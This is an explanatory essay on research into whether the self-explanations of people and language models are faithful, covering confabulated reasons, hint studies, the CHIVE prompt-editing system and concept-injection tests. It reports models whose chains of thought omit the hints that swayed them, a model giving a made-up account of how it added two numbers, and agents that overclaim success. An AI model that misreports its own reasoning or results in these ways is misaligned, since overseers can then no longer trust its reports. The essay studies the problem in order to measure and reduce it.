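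The most direct test of a rewarded habit would be to change the rewards. Researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same coding tasks, with graders rewarding one copy for confident reports of success and the other only for reports that matched the log. If the first copy then claimed success more often than the second after seeing a failed result, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask for a separate confession, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes. If the agent accurately confessed to a failure it had left out of its report, that would suggest it had the information when it wrote the report.

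## Reasons given after the fact

A log can show that a coding agent put its fix in the date parser, but not why. If the programmer asks, the agent will usually give a sensible reason, such as that other parts of the program use the parser too. People also explain their choices readily, but they may be working out a plausible reason, much as a stranger would, rather than observing what made them choose.

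### The rightmost stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the real experiment behind Bortolotti's example of the identical stockings. They asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have affected their choice.

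In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

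Nisbett and Wilson's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often can't say correctly what influenced a choice, even when they know about both the influence and the choice. The shoppers could see where the stockings lay.
2. People who have only read a description of the situation name the same influences as people who were in it.
3. If the people in the situation were consulting a memory of how they chose, their answers should differ from those of outsiders, who have no such memory.
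4. Both groups therefore probably rely on shared theories about what causes what, for example that people judge stockings by their knit and sheerness.
5. This means that someone can be right about her reasons without having observed them, if the usual theory happens to fit her case.

These theories are schemas for behaviour. They supply a missing cause in the same way that a schema for offices supplies missing books.

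The paper also reports the clearest test, a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and compared the ratings to work out how much each detail actually mattered. The participants then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw a file, said how much such details would affect them.

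The table shows how closely the participants' reports matched the outsiders' guesses and the real effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgement | Match with outsiders' guesses | Match with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants correctly reported what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but outsiders guessed just as accurately (0.98). On the other three judgements, both groups made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's. Researchers can therefore compare reports against an observer baseline, which measures how well an outsider can produce or predict the same report.

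The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The job-applicant study compared group averages, which would not show if one participant correctly reported that, unlike most people, she held the spilled coffee against the applicant. Critics who reanalysed that study concluded that participants had some access to their reasons.

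### Reasons that people and models can report

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. Introspection, it claims, can show a shopper how she went about deciding, but not what caused her to decide that way, so her failure to notice the effect of position doesn't show that her introspection is unreliable. Even if this is right, it doesn't make her explanation reliable, because the interviewers asked why she chose those stockings, which is a question about the cause. A programmer who asks an agent about its fix also wants to know the cause.

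Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, offer better evidence that people sometimes do know. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each home a value

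*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and picks the home with the higher value. Here *x*ᵢ is the home's score on attribute *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how much the person cares about that attribute. The researchers estimated these weights from the choices, allowing for people who used a shortcut such as looking at only one attribute. They then compared them with the weights that participants reported.

The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. People were less accurate when describing their method, including any shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% described the whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

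Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers still did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants seem to have had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence lacked. They may have gained it by introspection, though the researchers can't rule out that some people simply knew their own tastes.

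These results are consistent with the stocking experiment. The homes' attributes were on the screen, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Few people would list how far to the right a pair of stockings lies as one of its attributes. People seem to report fairly well on things they deliberately weigh up, but badly on influences they wouldn't think of as reasons.

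*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on GPT-4o. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase, and trained the model on 5,000 of the characters' choices. For instance, it learned to choose flats as "Macbeth" would without being shown how much Macbeth cared about ceiling height. The researchers then asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that it couldn't read its earlier choices. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training, so the trained model wasn't just guessing what most buyers want.

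Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to 0.74. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the model introspected. The training that taught it to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model added 36 and 59. Schools teach students to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

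Haiku used two processes at the same time. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Haiku answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

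The model had probably been trained on many explanations of the school method, and it learned from them how people describe addition. It learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting the answers to sums, and this did not require it to learn a description of its own method. Its explanation was therefore a confabulation that almost anyone could have predicted, because it came from the same theory of addition that an outsider would use.

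Haiku may have taken the question as a request for a way to do the sum, which is often what a teacher wants when asking a pupil the same question. Bortolotti's Swati similarly gave a good reason for a choice when the interviewer wanted the cause. The example also concerns only one sum and a model from 2024, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

### Planted hints

Tracing a model's activations takes a lot of work, so researchers have more often planted a cause for the model's answer and checked whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave models prompts that nudged them towards a wrong answer. In one version, the right answer to every example question was "(A)". The models often answered "(A)" to the next question as well, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers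 ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

These tests work only if the hint changes the model's answer, and newer models are harder to mislead. When a model ignores a hint, the test can't show whether it would have admitted using it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched how the model really decided.

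Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B. On a set of exam questions, the model rarely gave a consistently wrong answer, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong. They therefore gave hints toward right answers as well as wrong ones, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer.

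With their chains of thought switched off, the models rarely mentioned these hints. When the hint was the user's own opinion about who was to blame in a dispute, Qwen3.5-397B never named it as a reason, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so 1% of the time. When the hint was a cue in an exam question, such as a professor's supposed view, Qwen3.5-397B mentioned it 38% of the time and Qwen3-8B 9%. The models of 2026 may be influenced by fewer hints, but at least some of them still leave out the hints that affect them.

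A model that always blamed the hint would do no better. Karvonen and colleagues also showed the transcripts about disputes to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it why the other model had answered as it did. Opus named the user's opinion every time, even when that opinion had made no difference, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted admissions. It seems to have applied a general theory that models agree with their users.

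Gains on planted hints may also carry over poorly to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary test questions.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues built a system, CHIVE, that looks for the causes of things models already do, so researchers don't have to plant a cause themselves. It first collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour. It then proposes possible causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge then checks whether the results support the explanation. Each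 investigation costs about one or two dollars.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script's function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` to 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, leaving the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

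The other experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |

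Names that suggest limits seem to create an expectation that the function returns numbers between those limits. Gemma often did the calculation correctly but then stated a range that contradicted it. Even a comment that explained the calculation barely helped. The rest of the script did not contribute to the error, though an outsider might well have blamed it.

CHIVE also traced a confabulation to the model's instructions. The model had made up a file name for a tool call, even though the user hadn't supplied a file. Its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text", so it couldn't object. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

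A reason can also be wrong when the model writes it before acting. Qwen3-8B, with chain of thought on, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning noted that the show had been a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers, the model chose largely by position but gave a different reason that sounded plausible.

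Sometimes the chain of thought leaves out the cause altogether. Another user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peaceful description appeared in only 3 responses.

These experiments show which parts of a prompt affect the model, but not how it processes them. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured changes rather than CHIVE's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also excluded behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna after a small edit. The remaining cases have unusually clear causes, so they may make models look easier to explain than they are.

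Reading Gemma's activations didn't make its behaviour easier to predict. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read transcripts from Gemma and estimate the probability that a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Opus rated an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then gave Opus three tools that describe activations in words, but none improved this score. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal connection between them.

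### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also turned the experiments into training data by writing yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model would describe the range differently if someone renamed the two parameters. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

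They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training hadn't covered. Each model saw one of its own answers and was asked whether removing the hint would have changed it. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not the hint had mattered. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, answered yes in 67% and 12%.

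The other results were weaker. On exam questions, the trained Qwen3-8B recognised 83% of the hints that had mattered, but it also wrongly reported that the hint had mattered in 53% of the cases where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B almost never made that error, but it recognised only 45% of the hints that had mattered on exam questions and 11% of those that were a user's opinion.

On new CHIVE experiments, both trained models did about as well as Opus. They had clearly learned something about their own behaviour, but perhaps only what any model could learn from the same examples. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen's behaviour, then repeated this with questions about Llama's. Both times, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

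This is not evidence of self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an advantage might appear with more training data, and an earlier study with the same two models found one in a narrower test with hints.

Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The models learned to write confident, specific accounts of what had caused their behaviour, but the accounts were often wrong. When other models used these accounts to predict the effects of edits, the weaker ones did better than with the transcript alone, but the strongest did worse.

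### Explanations that help an outsider

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for trusting models' explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts what the first model will decide, once without the explanation and once with it.

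If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

This calculation, also used in the proposed test of programmers' predictions, gives the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% gains 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30%. A negative result would mean the explanations misled the predictor.

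The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this randomness explains only a minority of them. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

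To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain from each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
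| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in every family, so they contained something the others lacked. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, which means most of the benefit came from reasons an outsider could have given. The job-applicant study had a similar result for judgements of intelligence, where the shared theory happened to be right.

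A model could also have this small advantage without observing how it decides. If its weights lead it to treat chest pain as an important symptom, the same weights may lead it to mention chest pain when it explains a diagnosis. Another model, with different weights, might emphasize age more.

The averages also hide some bad failures. After 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The stated principle can't account for both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the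 same question.

Karvonen and colleagues found that models' explanations did not help predictors unless the models had been trained to give them. They suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the models had different things to explain. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked about cases that came with a short list of relevant facts, like the homes in Morris and colleagues' study. CHIVE covered unexpected behaviour, with causes such as parameter names and the order of a list, which are more like the position of the stockings. Models, like people, seem better at naming a cause when it is also an obvious reason.

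### Useful but wrong about the cause

An explanation can help an outsider predict a model's behaviour even if the stated cause is wrong. Suppose a model always picks the first show on a list but explains that it picks the most famous one. If users put the most famous show first on 80 of 100 lists, an observer who believes the explanation will be right 80 times. If the observer would have been right 30 times without the explanation, the normalized gain is 0.50 / 0.70, or 71%. That is nearly twice the highest overall gain for any model in Mayne and colleagues' study, even though fame had no influence on the choice. The observer could detect the mistake only on the 20 lists that start with a different show.

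Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing cases that differ in only one or two respects. But they took those cases from real data, where some facts tend to change together. If older patients in the data also tend to have higher blood pressure, an explanation that wrongly gives age as the reason may still predict many of the model's decisions.

Haiku's account of its addition would be even harder to disprove this way. The school method and Haiku's own method give the same answer for every sum Haiku gets right, so changing the numbers would reveal nothing unless the model made a mistake. The researchers found the difference by tracing the model's activations.

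Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, draws a similar distinction for models that explain human decisions. A model might predict what a person will choose and then add a plausible story about why. Wang argues that researchers should rule out this simpler possibility, for example by changing the supposed cause, before crediting a model with explaining a decision.

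How much this matters depends on what the programmer wants from the agent's explanation. "Other parts of the program use the parser" may be good enough if she only wants to guess where the agent will put its next fix, but she needs the real cause if she wants to change where it puts its fixes. Perhaps the agent chose the parser because the bug report contained the word "parser". She could test this by running the task 30 times with that word removed from the report, and another 30 times with the original report but nothing else in the program using the parser. If the fix moves only when she changes the report, the agent's stated reason, though a good one, was not why it chose the parser.

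## Whether self-reports draw on the model's own inner states

If the programmer's test had come out the other way, and the fix had moved once nothing else used the parser, the agent's stated reason would have been correct. She still wouldn't know where the agent got it. The agent might have given the reason most programmers would give and happened to be right, or the process that chose the parser might also have produced the reason. The difference matters most when an agent does something odd for an odd reason, because a stock explanation will usually be wrong, while one that depends on the actual process could still be right.

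### Three conditions

A self-report can meet three separate conditions, and each needs its own test.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The report matches how the model behaves or decides | Compare the report with the behaviour |
| Privileged access | The report uses information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks | Compare the model with an equally informed outsider |
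| Grounding | The state or process described causes the report | Change the state and see whether the report changes |

A model can describe itself accurately without special access to its own inner states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of program behind most chatbots. Training can teach a model to write this, and anyone who knows about chatbots could say the same.

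A report can also rest on privileged access without being grounded. Training might teach a model to choose noisy washing machines for a fictional character and, separately, to describe him as someone who likes noise. An outsider who read only the question couldn't know that he likes noise. But if researchers altered the part of the model that makes the choices, the description would stay the same.

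Finally, a grounded report can be unfaithful. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many gives a wrong reading that still depends on the person's weight. An agent's stated confidence could likewise rise and fall with some internal signal of certainty yet always be too high.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reserves "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. Other researchers use stricter or looser definitions, which explains some of the disagreement about whether models can introspect.

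### Comparing a model with its near twin

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. With models, researchers can also train the outsider on the same facts. In 2024, Felix Binder and his colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of their reply to a question. They then trained other models on the same facts about each model's behaviour. Each model predicted its own answers better than the others did.

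Binder's team acknowledged that the model might produce this result simply by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. Plunkett and colleagues point out that such self-simulation would be a very limited kind of introspection, because it gives the model access to what it would answer but not why.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also point out, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that one model may predict another badly just because the two differ in training data and many other ways. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained again from a different random initialization.

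Song and colleagues made this comparison with 21 open models, using pairs of sentences that differed in whether they were grammatical. They first calculated how strongly each model favoured one sentence over the other as a piece of text:

*D* = ln *P*(*S*₁) − ln *P*(*S*₂)

Here *P*(*S*₁) and *P*(*S*₂) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. If the first sentence is twice as probable as the second, *D* is 0.69. The researchers then asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If the model drew on its own knowledge to reply, its answers should follow its own *D* more closely than the *D* of a very similar model.

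Even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but once Song and colleagues allowed for this, no model had an extra advantage in predicting itself. They found the same when they asked models which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a random string of words and neither answer was correct. The models judged grammar well above chance, so misunderstanding the questions can't fully explain the result, but they hadn't been trained to predict themselves.

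### Clues that anyone could read

Sometimes a model reports an internal setting correctly because the answer shows in its writing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led by Song in which a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own sampling temperature. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, and after a "factual" one it reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

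A quantity computed from a model's activations may still be easy to guess from the text. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models example sentences with labels derived from the models' own activations, then asked them to label new sentences. The models did better than chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test with simple classifiers that saw only the input words' vectors, before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers did as well as the models or better at predicting labels taken from the main patterns in the activations. Another version of the test used labels that tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers replaced them with labels that still came from the activations but had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the models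 did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label.

Aoki and colleagues removed such clues from a test of whether models can control their own activations. They told a model to write the same sentence 50 times and gave it a score after each attempt. The score came from a formula that used the model's activations to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence was, but they told the model only to make the score as high as possible. In one group of sessions higher positivity earned a higher score, in another it earned a lower one, and in a third the scores were random. In the main example, positivity rose in all three groups, so the feedback wasn't the main cause. Feedback had an effect in some settings, but it was small and inconsistent across the four models and three sets of sentences.

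### When the model beats the outsider

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found clearer advantages by training models to describe themselves. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending with a line such as "Hint: B" and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. For comparison, they trained an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same data.

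The copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored only 8.9% and rarely predicted that a hint would matter. On a harder task, predicting the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from another sentence, the copy scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

Another experiment complicates the idea of privileged access. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which texts activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. An automated judge gave Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions an average score of 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's 70.3. But two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored slightly higher, at 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

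The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, and a closely related model can share it. The comparison with hints included only Qwen and Llama, so a model closely related to Qwen might have closed that gap too.

The studies reach different results partly because they test different things. A model can simulate the effect of a hint on a multiple-choice answer relatively easily. A trained copy of Qwen can probably work out what it would answer with and without the hint, while Llama would often answer differently. The probability of a whole sentence combines the probabilities of its tokens, and a model never needs to compute it when writing. Temperature is a setting of the software that draws the tokens, so the model can at most detect its effects on the text.

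Simulation would also be hard for CHIVE's questions, on which Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access. A model can't easily work out how an edit would change many long responses before it writes its answer, so it probably has to rely on general patterns that another model can learn just as well.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Even a model that predicts its own choices better than any outsider may not be reporting the process that produced them. To test whether it is, researchers need to know the correct report and make sure the model can't guess it from common sense. The random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave their characters meet both needs. Each preference had a weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

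Suppose a character choosing a washing machine gives noise a weight of 100 and price a weight of −40. On scales from 0 to 1, the first machine scores 0.8 for noise and 0.9 for price, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.2. The first machine's total is 100 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.9 = 44 and the second's is 100 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.2 = 22, so he picks the first, which is noisier and more expensive. A model that reported what most buyers want would wrongly give noise a negative weight.

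Common sense therefore can't explain why GPT-4o's reports followed its choices fairly well. But the experiment couldn't show whether the reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices or on a separate tendency to describe each character correctly.

### Good choices come before good reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained several sizes of Qwen3 on the choices of 100 characters, each with preferences about five attributes, but never trained them to report those preferences. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights inferred from a model's choices and the intended weights. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights inferred from its choices and the weights it reports.

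In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the two developed at different times:

| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well for its characters but reported their preferences poorly. By 3,000 steps, its choices were only a little better, but its reports had become nearly as accurate as its choices. A tester who judged the 1,000-step model by its choices would have had little reason to distrust its reports.

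Qwen3-32B had been moderately faithful before this training, probably because common sense shaped both its choices and its reports. Training replaced the preferences behind its choices with random ones, and its reports took longer to reflect the change. The model produced these results without a chain of thought. When the researchers let the same versions reason before answering, the early drop in faithfulness was much smaller, though they checked this in only one training run.

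To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues looked at where the model stored the preferences. Qwen3-32B processes text in 64 layers, each passing its results to the next. The researchers had put everything the model learned about the characters into small sets of weights added to each layer, so they could remove these layer by layer and see when choices and reports got worse. The faithful version depended on weights five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful version.

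They suggest that the model already has a way to put stored information into words, but that it works only on information that arrives early enough. A second experiment supports this idea. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, never learned to report its preferences when training changed all of them. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the improvement didn't come merely from changing fewer weights.

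### Using the same parts to choose and to report

If a report is grounded, the model should use some of the same parts to choose and to report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character and chose well for that character. The model that started from the early version of Qwen3-32B reported badly, while the one that started from the later version reported well.

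For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing, and how much it contributed to reporting. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are these two contributions for part *i*, the similarity between the tasks is

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√(Σ *a*ᵢ²) √(Σ *b*ᵢ²))

The result is 1 if both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the parts' contributions to the two tasks are unrelated. If three parts contribute 3, 4 and 0 to choosing and 4, 3 and 0 to reporting, the result is 24/25, or 0.96.

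The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, both choosing and reporting relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The unfaithful models seem to have stored the preferences in layers too late for the reporting process to use them.

These estimates are approximations, so Atkinson and colleagues also switched off all but the parts of the model that mattered most for one task, then tested it on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their normal behaviour. This is good evidence that the faithful models' reports and choices had a common cause.

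However, all the faithful models had the same starting point and all the unfaithful ones had another, so some of the difference could come from the starting points. A further comparison avoids this problem by looking at 100 characters within the early version of Qwen3-32B. The model tended to use more similar computation for the characters it described more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.20.

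The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through a process unrelated to its choices. Checking its reports against its behaviour would not reveal this as long as the behaviour stayed the same.

### Injecting a concept

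Preferences are stable tendencies that a model learns in training. To test reports about a passing state, researchers have to create the state themselves to know what the correct report is. Lindsey did this by adding a concept to a model's activations. To represent "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations produced by the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Adding this difference to the model's activations while it reads an unrelated text makes it process that text as though bread were relevant.

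Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy: the report describes the state correctly.
2. Grounding: the report would change if the state were different.
3. Internality: the model doesn't learn about the state from its own writing. If it keeps mentioning bread and then concludes that it must be thinking about bread, an outsider could have concluded the same.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before putting this into words. An injected concept might simply make "bread" a likely word, so that a sentence beginning "I am thinking about" happens to end with it.

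To address the last two, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

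The injections don't seem to have made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, since they didn't have this effect on unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no". Lindsey considers the fourth criterion unproven because the answers give only indirect evidence of it.

When the model failed to report an injected concept accurately, the concept could still affect its words. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With stronger injections, the concept could take over the answer, as when a model injected with "dust" described seeing a speck of it.

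Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness and swapped words. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on those earlier activations, even though it was wrong to accept a word it hadn't chosen.

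### Does the model detect the injection or only something odd?

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's main test includes only normal trials and trials with an injection. A model could succeed by detecting that something is unusual, even if it cannot identify the cause as a change to its activations. They compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. Such a rule could be accurate and grounded, but few people would call it self-awareness.

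A third kind of trial therefore used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, which made the text unusual without directly changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the original two kinds of trial, but they often classed the strange prompts as injections. This could have been a reasonable answer, because the test gave them no option to attribute the strangeness to the prompt. When they had that option, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

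These results count against the claim that the open models recognised an injection as such. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two interventions apart.

A general sense that something is odd can't fully explain how models name the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so any effect had to come from the activations the model had kept. They could often read from an inner layer which concept the model was about to choose from a list. In the best setting, the model correctly favoured "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it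 never identified "cats" or "bread".

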